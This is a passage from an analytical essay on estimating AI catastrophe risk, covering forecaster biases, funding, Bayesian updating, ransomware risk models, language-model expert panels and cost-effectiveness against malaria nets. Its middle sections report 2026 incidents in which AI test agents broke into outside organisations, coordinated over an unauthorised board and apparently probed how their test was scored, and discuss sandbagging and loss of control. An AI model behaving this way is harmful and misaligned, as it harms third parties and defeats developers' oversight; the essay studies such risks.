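### Reasons for them to be too low

Some of the same habits can lower estimates. titotal mentions normalcy bias, the tendency to expect the future to resemble the present, which leads people to ignore warnings of natural disasters. People may also avoid information that would make them feel doomed. Deference can raise or lower estimates. In a field where most people expect nothing unusual, a newcomer who worries about extinction has a reason to keep quiet.

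There is better evidence that forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI. The tournament's participants underestimated it, superforecasters most of all, and a newer group of experts seems to have made the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert in this group expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute says recent results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

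Narayanan and Kapoor recommended that anyone who used the tournament's figures at all should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that specialists forecast worse. The tournament's results don't support that advice. When the Forecasting Research Institute later scored the forecasts, it found that the specialists had done as well as the superforecasters overall and better on AI.

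These errors do not simply cancel out. The upward biases would directly affect estimates of extinction risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not measure them. Researchers have measured the downward error in forecasts of how fast AI will progress, but not in forecasts of how dangerous it will be. Someone who expected slow progress and estimated a 1% risk may reasonably raise that estimate after seeing faster progress, which leaves less time for precautions. Someone whose 1% estimate already assumed powerful AI within ten years has much less reason to change it.

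### Who pays for the forecasts

Open Philanthropy, the main funder of work against AI catastrophe, has also paid for much of the research on how likely one is. Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith wrote their reports for it, and it has also funded the Forecasting Research Institute. *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists two grants in February 2025 totalling $10.08 million over three years, partly for research into forecasting existential risk. Open Philanthropy recommended a further $1.07 million for the institute's panel of AI experts. Its smaller awards include a $75,000 prize for the report on the tournament and $150,000 for the project that brought worried and sceptical forecasters together.

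In a hostile 2026 article about effective altruists' influence on AI policy, the Stanford Review calls the institute "majority-funded" by Coefficient Giving. The grant pages list large sums but not the institute's total income, which is needed to confirm the share.

A funder that already believes in a danger may prefer researchers who agree, and researchers who hope for another grant may avoid disappointing it. The published results don't suggest that researchers had to produce high numbers. The institute reported the superforecasters' 0.38% prominently and received a prize for the report, and Bates won one for arguing that the risk was probably below 3%. Participants in the tournament, not the institute's staff, supplied the forecasts. But a funder can influence research without asking for a particular answer. Open Philanthropy's staff helped choose the worried participants in the 2023 study,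 and the funder's interests also affect which questions researchers study.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting bodies be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that several kinds of institution, including universities and governments, check influential models. They are thinking mainly of AI companies, but the advice also suits foundations. An institute that specialises in forecasting existential risk can report a low risk and still have work to do, but it would find it much harder to conclude, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that such forecasts are not worth using.

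## What the AI incidents of 2026 add to the evidence

Most of the estimates described so far were made before any AI system had done much that resembled the disasters in question. The sceptics in the 2023 project had wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems, and by 2026 they had an example to consider.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. METR, which published a brief independent investigation the same month, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged over 70,000 messages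 and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

These events confirmed some of what had been speculation. Large numbers of AI agents can attack an outside organisation that their developer never meant them to touch, while communicating in ways the developer hadn't allowed. But for an AI catastrophe to happen, people would also have to fail to stop the agents, and the harm would have to spread from one company's servers to a large share of humanity. The July attack lasted three days and came nowhere near meeting either condition.

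### How far an incident should move an estimate

An incident should raise someone's estimate if it was likelier in a world heading for catastrophe than in a world that isn't. The ratio of these two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

New odds = old odds × P(incident | catastrophe) / P(incident | no catastrophe)

Suppose an incident was three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Someone who started with a 1% chance of catastrophe would go from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 3 to 99, or about 3%. Someone who started at 10% would go from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 3 to 9, or 25%. The two people agree about the evidence, but the gap between their estimates has grown from 9 percentage points to 22. The same evidence would raise the median estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from 0.38% to 1.1% for superforecasters and from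 3% to 8.5% for AI experts. Someone who started at one in a million would move to three in a million and would still see no reason to fund the work.

A ratio of three could mean that such an incident had a 90% chance of happening in a doomed world and a 30% chance in a safe one. If the chance in a safe world was 80%, the ratio is only 1.125, and a 10% probability that the world is doomed rises to 11%. No argument about the doomed world can then raise the ratio much, because even if the incident was certain there, the ratio would be 1.25.

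People who use these figures should also lower their estimates when nothing happens. With chances of 90% and 30%, a year without an incident has a likelihood ratio of 10% to 70%, or one-seventh, and should cut an estimate of 10% to about 1.6%. Someone who would have kept their estimate near 10% after a quiet year can't consistently raise it to 25% after an incident, unless they thought such an incident unlikely in either world. With chances of 3% and 1%, the likelihood ratio for an incident is still three, but a quiet year would have changed the estimate very little.

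Later disclosures should raise the risk estimate less than the first one did, because the incidents were not independent. Two independent incidents, each three times as likely in a doomed world, would raise a 10% estimate to 50%. But the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches all happened in tests of hacking ability, within a few months and with broadly similar systems. Once one company had discovered what its agents could do in a badly sealed test, a similar discovery at another company was much less surprising in either kind of world, so it deserves a likelihood ratio closer to 1.

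### Early warning or ordinary security failure?

People can agree on all this arithmetic and still disagree about the ratio, because they see different kinds of event in the same facts.

One view is that OpenAI had an ordinary security failure. It asked its agents to hack, and they hacked something outside the test because the barriers around the test were inadequate. Companies have always made such mistakes with new technology, and would probably make them even if AI turns out to be quite manageable. On this view, the incident was likely either way, so the likelihood ratio is barely above 1.

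The other view is that this was loss of control on a small scale. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but hundreds of them joined an attack that served their own progress in the test. Breaking into a company to find out how a test is scored is a step towards the tampering with rewards that Karnofsky described in 2016, though METR's conclusion about motive doesn't show that the agents would have resisted being shut down. If instrumental convergence holds, an agent with an ordinary goal can still find it useful to break into someone's computers, so it isn't very reassuring that these agents weren't after power or money.

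The attack's quick containment is also evidence. If an attack like this is three times as likely in a doomed world, but quick containment is only half as likely there, the combined ratio is 1.5, which raises a 10% probability of doom to about 14%. How much credit the containment deserves is also disputable, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved.

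The incident also bears on a part of the argument that many low estimates already allowed for. The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions mainly doubted his later premises. Even if the incidents of 2026 proved his first three premises, which they cannot, the superforecasters' answers on the remaining premises would multiply to only 0.5%, compared with 25% for Carlsmith's.

Nobody can measure the likelihood ratio, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extinction forecasts also applies to it. A ratio somewhat above 1 seems right because the agents' coordination goes beyond a simple security gap, but a large ratio is hard to defend because the tests invited hacking. A ratio between 1 and 3 would turn an earlier estimate of 3% into one between 3% and 8.5%, which is a narrower range than people's estimates covered before July.

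### Replacing one guess with many smaller ones

Another way to use new evidence is to estimate the parts of a particular scenario instead of the overall probability. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which split a reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call the combination of causal scenarios and numerical estimates *risk modelling*. They complain that AI companies mostly measure what their systems can do. A high score on a hacking test is an input to a risk model, but it doesn't show who would use the system, against whom, or how much damage would follow.

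Carlsmith's six premises were already a model of this kind, but he had to supply every probability himself. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure that relies more on data. The modellers choose a scenario with a specific attacker, target and method, and divide it into factors that an expert can judge. They estimate a baseline for each factor in a world without useful AI. Then they choose a test of AI ability and ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a system that could solve the test's tasks up to a certain difficulty. Finally, a computer simulation combines the answers into a range for the total harm.

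For a crime, the total is a product of four factors:

Annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The attacker must complete every necessary step, so the chance of success is itself a product of the chances for each step. If either of two methods would complete a step, and they have independent chances p and q of working, the chance of completing that step is p + q − pq.

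### A ransomware model in numbers

Murray and colleagues' best-documented example is a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, in which criminals steal and lock its files and demand payment. The attackers rank in the middle of a five-level scale that runs from amateurs to the most capable states. The table gives the baseline for three of the steps, with the range the modellers considered plausible. It also shows a test of their review process, in which they secretly replaced the three figures with false ones before an expert checked the model.

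| Step | Baseline | Plausible range | False figure | Expert's reaction to the false figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the attackers' software on the victim's machines | 50% | 20–90% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files worth a ransom | 90% | 75–95% | 25% | Would not expect this to be a major obstacle |

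Murray and colleagues conclude that the review works, at least for cybersecurity, because the expert leaned towards the original figure each time. This is modest support, because they had warned him that some values might be false, he was only one person, and he called a figure that had risen from 70% to 90% only "a little high". The modellers also warned that the source material for all three original estimates was weak.

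The three baseline figures multiply to 31.5%. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, report that the model also assumes that 30% of victims pay a ransom of $550,000, so a successful attack brings in $165,000 on average. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year and that every other step always succeeds. The expected ransom total is then 2,000 × 0.315 × $165,000, or about $104 million a year.

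Suppose that a better AI system raises the chance of running the software from 50% to 65% and of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 80%. It also attracts 20 more groups and lets each make 24 attempts. The probabilities of the three steps now multiply to 46.8%, and the total harm is 2,880 × 0.468 × $165,000, or about $222 million. The harm has more than doubled, though no single factor has grown by more than 30%. Such a model could also show a funder where help would count most. For example, better defences that cut the chance of gaining administrator rights from 80% to 40% would halve the total, whatever the other factors were.

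The real calculation uses ranges, because best guesses can mislead when the uncertainty is lopsided. Suppose the number of groups could be anything from 50 to 750, with 100 the likeliest figure. The distribution that Murray and colleagues use for such quantities has a mean of

(lowest + 4 × likeliest + highest) / 6

which here is 200, twice the best guess. The simulation works much like Bates's, except that each run draws every factor from the ranges of a single expert, picked at random, so it doesn't mix optimists with pessimists.

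### What nine cyber models found

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a major state. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI in the ransomware scenario, and nine accepted. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters and answered again.

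The researchers used two collections of hacking tasks to set the levels of ability. They asked experts, in effect, what criminals could achieve with an AI system if a given task was the hardest it could reliably solve. Answering requires a considerable leap, because an expert must infer from a system's ability to solve a certain task how many more gangs would take up extortion. The experts differed much more about such quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third of it, and another gave the same answer for all five levels.

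For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues relied on a language model playing five different cybersecurity specialists. In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated harm was higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a system that could solve every task in the tests. The increase came mostly from more attackers in some scenarios and from more successful or more damaging attacks in others.

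The two exceptions, espionage by a major state and ransomware against large companies, show how the method can go wrong. The simulated specialists said that unreliable AI tools might slow skilled attackers down, which is plausible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean of a lopsided quantity even if the best guess stays the same. So part of the apparent fall in risk was an artifact of how the specialists expressed their uncertainty. In the ransomware scenario that both kinds of panel assessed, the human experts expected a much larger rise in total harm than the simulated ones did, more than ten times larger in some comparisons. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

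They publish the numbers anyway so that other experts can say exactly which ones they reject. The models also make predictions that someone could check within a few years. Murray and colleagues say one model predicts that ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise substantially once AI can solve all the tasks in one of the collections. They say the rise would be large enough for companies that monitor cybercrime to notice. If AI reaches that level and the attacks don't increase, the model needs revising. Nobody can test a forecast of extinction by 2100 this way. The ransomware test would still be rough, because AI keeps improving while criminals and defenders change their methods for other reasons.

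### The problems that modellers list themselves

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists what AI risk models still lack, based on a workshop of 22 experts. Murray is one of the co-authors, so the criticism comes partly from inside the field.

Validating the models is the hardest problem. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes being modelled haven't happened, and events that came close are poorly documented. Nobody can show that a model is valid without comparing it with outcomes, yet people build these models to avoid those outcomes. The July break-in is better documented than most incidents, because both OpenAI and METR published reports. But a count of near misses gives the rate of disasters only if someone also knows what share of near misses turn into disasters. Investigators can't learn that share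 from AI incidents alone, whereas in aviation they also have crashes to study.

Incident records are also biased. Companies choose what to disclose, reports often leave out what the AI system contributed, and damage estimates vary widely between sources. Workshop participants pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and people in aviation can use instead of reporting directly to the regulator. They suggested a similar neutral body for AI, with legal protection for those who report in good faith. Without one, a laboratory that reports its accidents may look more dangerous than one that hides them.

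Another problem is that the steps depend on each other. A system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so the chances of success at both steps rise together. Most current models treat the steps as independent, which can make very bad outcomes look too rare, as in the earlier example of the competent and incompetent worlds. But modelling the links takes many more estimates, because five factors have 10 pairs and ten factors have 45, and experts would have to guess most of these too. Participants doubted that adding detail helps when there is so little data, since it can make an answer look more accurate than it is.

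Every model also leaves scenarios out. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods give something like a lower bound on the total risk, which may be enough for comparing defences but not for declaring a system safe. Murray and colleagues say that their own method probably underestimates harm when a few extreme events account for most of it, and that such events need separate models. This is a serious limitation for judging the risk of catastrophe, because catastrophes are those extreme events. Even an excellent model of ordinary ransomware may be of almost no use for estimating the chance that an AI system disables a country's hospitals and power stations at once.

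Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage but the same ranking of which defences would prevent more of it. That ranking would help a funder choose between two AI grants, but it wouldn't help much in choosing between AI and malaria nets, because that comparison depends on the total damage.

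### Language models in place of experts

Human panels are slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz say a three-round study takes three or four months, and a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants published in 1990 needed several hundred experts and took years. An AI system may be obsolete before a panel has finished discussing it. Lorenz and Fritz therefore tested whether language models could do the experts' work. They gave five copies of a model different professional backgrounds and had each write an estimate and its reasons. Another copy summarised the arguments anonymously, and the five were then asked to revise their estimates.

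The true chance that a future attack succeeds is unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a set of hacking tasks and asked the panel to estimate it from other agents' scores. Estimates from the two leading models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about five percentage points on average. The panels did far worse when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and tests, which suggests that their accuracy had depended on relevant knowledge. These results are good evidence that language models can estimate other AI systems' test scores, but estimating a score from a table of similar scores is much easier than estimating how many criminals will adopt a new tool.

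Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat earlier studies of human experts. In one study, two human panels had estimated the chance that attackers with AI of various abilities could develop working malicious software, and their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of one human panel by 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The simulated panels usually agreed with humans when conditions were close to a known baseline, but diverged when they had to extrapolate or estimate an open-ended number. In a study of sea-level rise, both models' central estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about half the human estimate. Funders most need help with extrapolation, but neither human nor simulated panels have been shown to be accurate at it.

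In the ransomware model, most of the simulated experts misread a question about the size of a ransom. It asked for the average amount handed over by victims who pay, but they averaged over all successful attacks, including those where the victim doesn't pay. Lorenz and Fritz found the misunderstanding in the written reasoning and easily fixed it by rewording the question and running it again. Repeating the question with a human panel would have meant asking busy people for more of their time.

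The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges they called plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. Giving the panelists different backgrounds also added little variety to their estimates. Before any discussion, two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points. Five simulated specialists therefore provide something closer to one opinion than five. Karnofsky's rule that agreement counts only when the estimates are independent applies especially to them.

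### Why misuse is easier to model than loss of control

Murray and colleagues hope to extend their method to situations in which an AI system escapes human control, but the ransomware example relies on a baseline that those situations lack. Criminals already extort money without AI, so modellers can start from a record of attacks and estimate how much AI adds. If an expert says that AI will double the number of ransomware attacks, modellers can double the existing rate. Loss of control can't happen without an AI system, so the rate without AI is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero.

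Cybersecurity specialists also share a standard list of the steps in an attack, which the American non-profit MITRE compiled from real cases. Jackson and colleagues note that nothing equivalent exists for loss of control. Two teams could divide the same imagined takeover into quite different steps and have no real case to show which division was better. A misuse scenario also specifies the attacker's aim, but the main dispute about loss of control is over what the system will try to do, which can't be determined by testing its hacking ability.

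The July incident falls between the two. It was a cyberattack, which modellers know how to divide into steps, but the attackers were AI agents and no criminal was using them. When Murray and colleagues published their method in December 2025, they noted that experts had suggested adding AI agents as a new kind of attacker. They thought their preference for historically common scenarios was probably justified for the next 12 months, because novel ones were likely to be a fairly small part of the risk. The break-in came seven months later. It shows how quickly a list based on past attacks can become incomplete, though it doesn't prove Murray and colleagues wrong, since ordinary cybercrime may still do far more damage.

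It also casts doubt on the models' input data. All these methods infer danger from test results, and METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored. A system that understands the scoring might look more capable than it is, or hide what it can do. Murray and colleagues warn that if AI systems deliberately underperform in tests, every model based on those tests will underestimate the risk, and that this possibility could outweigh all the other uncertainties. Simulated experts can't provide an independent check, because they are built in much the same way as the systems whose danger they estimate.

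## From a probability to a price: cost-effectiveness estimates for reducing AI risk

Suppose a funder believes that AI has a 3% chance of killing everyone. To decide whether to pay for a new safety laboratory, the funder also needs to know how much the laboratory would lower that risk and how much good the same money could do elsewhere.

People who make these estimates usually count in *basis points*. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, or a 1-in-10,000 chance. Suppose that $1 billion of grants would lower the risk from 3% to 2.99%. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

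8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

so each life costs $1,250. Donors commonly put the cost of saving a life through the best malaria charities at $4,000 to $5,000. On these figures AI work is three or four times better, even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

This result is easy to reverse. If the grants lower the risk by only a hundredth of a basis point, each life costs $125,000 and malaria nets are far more cost-effective. Grants can also do harm, for instance by speeding up the development of dangerous systems, as critics say Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI did. Suppose $1 billion in grants has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by one basis point and a 45% chance of raising it by one. The expected reduction is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 basis points, so each life costs $12,500. If the chance of harm is 49%, each life costs $62,500, and at 50% the expected reduction is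 zero.

A funder who can save a life with malaria nets for $4,250 should prefer AI work only if $1 billion buys a net reduction in risk of at least 0.3 basis points. The size of that reduction depends on the disputed probability of catastrophe, because a grant can't remove more risk than exists. Suppose $1 billion removes one three-hundredth of the risk, a fraction made up for this example. It then removes one basis point from the 3% that AI experts gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but only 0.13 from the superforecasters' 0.38%. The price per life is $1,250 using the experts' estimate and nearly $10,000 using the superforecasters', so the choice between AI work and malaria nets depends on which group is right. It depends just as much on the true value of the made-up fraction.

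### The reduction per dollar

Researchers can test malaria nets by giving them to some villages and not others, then comparing deaths. They can't test AI grants this way because there is only one world, and so no comparison group. A fall in risk from 3% to 2.99% is also far too small to show up in any survey of experts. Funders can see whether a laboratory publishes useful research or a campaign changes a law, but they have to guess how much that reduces the risk.

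Most of the available figures are guesses of this kind. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021) treats about $100 million as a comfortable price for a well-supported risk reduction of one basis point (0.01 percentage points), and perhaps $300 million if the grant is urgent, but leans against paying $1 billion. These are opinions about what the reduction is worth to a funder, not estimates of what it would cost to achieve. The proposed *.01% Fund* would have looked for projects that could achieve a reduction of that size for between $100 million and $1 billion. Its author later called that range "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust", but didn't think it was crazy, partly because other people had independently arrived at similar numbers.

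It is hard to know how independent these estimates were. Laura Duffy, in a 2023 report for the research group Rethink Priorities, cites an estimate by the forecaster Eli Lifland that work on existential and other global catastrophic risks saves a life for $125 to $1,250. That exactly matches $100 million to $1 billion per basis point for a population of 8 billion, and Duffy describes Lifland's assumptions as rough but commonly made. Another writer got $34 million to $340 million per basis point by working backwards from someone's opinion that a fund for reducing existential risk did 10 to 100 times as much good as a charity that saves a life for $4,250. The writer warned that this was the wrong way to find the cost. A funder who used the result to show that the work beats malaria nets would be arguing in a circle, because the calculation assumes that it does.

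### Open Philanthropy's rough calculations

Outside AI, Coefficient Giving applies an explicit standard. In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces, one of its staff explains that its health and wellbeing teams want each dollar to produce 1,000 units of benefit. They would therefore pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing the Jones Act, a law that restricts shipping between American ports, ten years early. The rule behind this is

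Highest price = added probability of success × value of success / required benefit per dollar

The figures imply that early repeal is worth 170 billion units, since 0.01 × 170 billion / 1,000 = 1.7 million. Economists can estimate that value from data on ships and trade, so the 1% is the main guess. For AI catastrophe, the value of success is also uncertain, because it depends on how many people would die and whether future generations count.

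In about 2023, a member of Open Philanthropy's cause prioritisation team said that the team was producing many new back-of-the-envelope calculations to help compare grants, including AI grants with pandemic prevention grants. He added that the results depended heavily on assumptions such as the probability of catastrophe, on which the organisation had no house view. The team was considering regular surveys of senior staff about their beliefs.

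The estimated cost of saving a life through a grant depends on how likely the grantmaker thinks an AI catastrophe is. Suppose that a $10 million grant would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk from AI. A grantmaker who puts the risk at 20% will expect the grant to save 160,000 lives at about $63 each. One who puts it at 1% will expect 8,000 lives at $1,250 each. Both can approve the grant without settling their disagreement, as can anyone who puts the risk above about 0.3%. A third grantmaker who puts it at 0.1% would expect to pay $12,500 per life and would fund malaria nets instead. All three assume that the grant would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk, and they could all be wrong about that.

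An older calculation shows that even the direction of an effect can depend on a guess. In its early years, Open Philanthropy examined whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk of human extinction. It used a survey from a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks, in which the median participant gave a 19% chance of extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. The researcher spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 and assumed that safe advanced AI would end those other dangers. On these assumptions, AI arriving one year sooner removes 14/85, or about 0.165 points, of other risk.

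But faster progress also leaves one year less to prepare for AI. If 20 more years of safety research would halve the AI risk, each lost year adds 2.5/20 = 0.125 percentage points, and faster progress still makes humanity slightly safer overall. If ten years would be enough, each lost year adds 0.25 points, and faster progress increases the total risk. The break-even point is about 15 years, and nobody knows how long halving the risk would take. Open Philanthropy concluded only that the net effect was unclear. It also had little confidence in the conference's figures, partly because people who attend such conferences are probably more worried than most.

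### What $100 million might buy

Rethink Priorities tried to handle these uncertainties with a computer simulation, the Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model, published in 2023. The model converts the benefits of malaria nets, farm animal campaigns and work on existential risk into a common unit, roughly a year of healthy human life, and estimates how many units each produces per $1,000. Users enter a range for every input instead of a single figure. For existential risk, the inputs include the yearly chance of extinction in different eras, the share of that risk a project removes, the chance that the project backfires and the size of the future population. The simulation then draws 150,000 random combinations of inputs, randomly determining in each whether the project works, and produces a spread of possible outcomes as well as an average.

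Duffy used a similar method to ask whether work on existential risk is worth paying for if only the next few generations count. She valued everyone living in the next 120 to 180 years equally, ignored everyone after that, and considered twelve hypothetical outcomes of spending $100 million. The table shows six of them, with malaria nets for comparison. Basis points in the table are per $1 billion spent.

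| | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Basis points if good | Expected basis points | Healthy years per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.2 | 13 |
| Malaria nets | | | | | 19 |
| Scenario 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.8 | 88 |
| Scenario 5 | 90% | 55% | 1 to 10 | 1.5 | 200 |
| Scenario 6 | 90% | 90% | 1 to 10 | 3.2 | 374 |
| Scenario 7 | 90% | 90% | 5 to 15 | 7.2 | 844 |
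| Scenario 10 | 90% | 90% | 50 to 150 | 72 | 8,525 |

Scenario 5 shows how the expected figure arises. Take a benefit of 4 basis points, and suppose that any harm is 30% as large as the benefit would have been. Both values are well inside her ranges. The expected reduction is then

0.9 × 4 × (0.55 − 0.45 × 0.3) = 1.5

If the harm could be as large as the benefit, the same calculation would give 0.36. Duffy acknowledges that assuming smaller harms favours work on existential risk, as does assuming that $100 million has a good chance of having some effect.

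Because the figures are so rough, she treats two causes as comparable unless one looks at least ten times better than the other. By this standard, work on existential risk clearly beats malaria nets only if $1 billion reduces the risk by more than about 1.5 basis points. In her results, the two are equally cost-effective at roughly 0.2 basis points. She considers the scenarios above 50 basis points implausible because they exceed even optimistic researchers' estimates. But she chose the scenarios herself, and the simulation doesn't show which of them describes a real grant.

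She also examined funders who are averse to achieving nothing or making the world worse. When she gave such outcomes slightly more weight than equally large benefits, every project with a 45% chance of harm became worse than doing nothing. Projects with a 90% chance of a good effect mostly fared better. For a cautious funder, finding out whether a grant could backfire may therefore be more useful than refining the estimate of its benefits.

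### Counting future generations

Many people who work on existential risk think that $1,250 per life greatly understates the value of preventing extinction, because it leaves out everyone who would live later. Suppose that humanity could last another 800,000 years with a steady population of 8 billion and lives of 80 years. About 10 billion people would be born each century, or 80 trillion in total. If $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction this century by one basis point, it saves 8 billion expected lives at 12.5 cents each. If the reduction is a hundred times smaller, each life costs $12.50. The number of future lives would be larger if humanity settled other planets. Someone who accepts this calculation doesn't need a very accurate estimate of the reduction per dollar, because almost any positive figure would make the work more cost-effective than malaria nets.

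But the sum assumes that nothing else will wipe out humanity once it gets through this century. Thorstad, the philosopher who gave Carlsmith's scenario a probability of 1 in 5 million, has shown how much depends on this. Let v be the value of each century that humanity survives, and let r be the chance of extinction in every century. The expected value of the future is

(1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + (1 − r)³v + … = v(1 − r)/r

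If humanity gets through this century, it gains v for this century and still has an expected future worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these make v/r. A project that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of getting through by f × r, so its value is

f × r × v/r = f × v

The level of risk cancels out because a higher risk means more danger to remove now but, if it continues in later centuries too, less of a future to protect. Eliminating this century's risk completely (f = 1) would gain the value of one extra century, whether the risk was 1% or 50%. This is awkward for anyone who argues both that humanity is in great danger and that its future is astronomically valuable, because a danger that persists makes the future short.

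One reply is that later centuries might be worth more than this one because the population will grow. But with a 20% risk in every century, the value of each century would have to be 25% higher than the last to offset the falling chance of reaching it. Spreading through space at a constant speed isn't enough, because the settled volume grows with the cube of time, so its growth rate eventually drops below any fixed percentage.

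A stronger reply is that the risk won't stay constant. Perhaps humanity is passing through a dangerous period, often called the *time of perils*, after which the risk will fall and remain low. If the risk is r this century and s in every later one, getting through this century is worth v/s, and the project's value becomes

f × r × v/s = f × v × (r/s)

If the risk is 20% now and falls to 0.1% per century afterwards, the project is worth 200 times as much as it would be under constant risk. The table gives the price per life under each assumption. The rows that count future people assume 10 billion births per century.

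| Who counts, and what happens later | 1 basis point per $1 billion | The same, with a 45% chance of equal harm | 0.01 basis points per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today | $1,250 | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| Everyone, with 20% risk in every century | $200 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Everyone, with 1% risk in every century | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Everyone, with 20% risk now and 0.1% per century later | $1 | $10 | $100 |
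| Everyone, with 800,000 years and no later risk | $0.13 | $1.25 | $12.50 |

Thorstad's argument therefore defeats the claim that the stakes are astronomical, but not the case for AI grants. Even with a constant 20% risk, AI work still saves lives more cheaply than malaria nets, which cost $4,250 per life saved, unless each dollar reduces the risk very little. This comparison slightly undervalues nets, since children who survive malaria may also have descendants. A reader made a similar complaint about Rethink Priorities' 2023 model, which counts the benefits of preventing extinction over 1,000 years but uses an existing figure for health charities.

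To rely on the last two rows, a funder needs evidence that the risk will fall far and stay low. Toby Ord has estimated the existential risk this century at 1 in 6. For humanity to have even a 1-in-10,000 chance of lasting another 800,000 years, the average risk per century would have to be below about 0.12%, less than a hundredth of Ord's estimate. If the risk instead stays at 20% for five centuries rather than one, humanity has only a 41% chance of surviving the other four, and most of the value of surviving this century shrinks accordingly.

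The risk of catastrophe might fall in the future. Safe advanced AI might help people control other dangers, as Open Philanthropy assumed in its early calculation, and settlements on other planets could survive a disaster on Earth. But Open Philanthropy noted that nuclear weapons could remain highly destructive in a world with advanced AI, and a hostile AI could presumably follow people into space. Technology has so far given humanity more ways to destroy itself, and people may well invent others. Nobody has observed a civilisation emerging from a period of high risk, so the evidence consists of arguments about what future people will be able to do.

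Rethink Priorities opened a fund in 2026 that uses a newer model to help divide donations among causes. Its staff said they had largely assumed a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but later falls. They listed this as a weakness because the risk might instead stay flat or rise again later. Partly for this reason, the fund combines 14 sets of assumptions, five of which ignore everything more than 100 years from now.

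### When rare outcomes decide the average

The 2023 model stops counting after 1,000 years unless the user chooses a longer period. When Rethink Priorities allowed a long future, the average value of work on existential risk varied between positive and negative from one simulation run to the next, even with 150,000 draws. The average stabilized only after billions of draws.

Suppose a simulation estimates a project's value by averaging random draws. One draw in a million is worth 10²⁰, because the project saves a civilisation that goes on to settle the galaxy. Another one in a million is worth minus 9 × 10¹⁹, because the project destroys that civilisation. The rest are close to zero. The true average is 10 trillion, but a run of about 150,000 draws has only about a one in seven chance of including the good outcome, and about the same chance of including the bad one. The computed average can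 therefore be hugely positive, hugely negative or close to zero. A funder making a few dozen grants is in a similar position, and will almost certainly never see either extreme outcome.

The value depended mainly on how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads through space, both of which Rethink Priorities calls radically uncertain. The model also draws every input independently, but if projects are more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would have spread quickly, the average could become massively negative. Rethink Priorities had no particular reason to expect such a link, but nobody has studied the question much.

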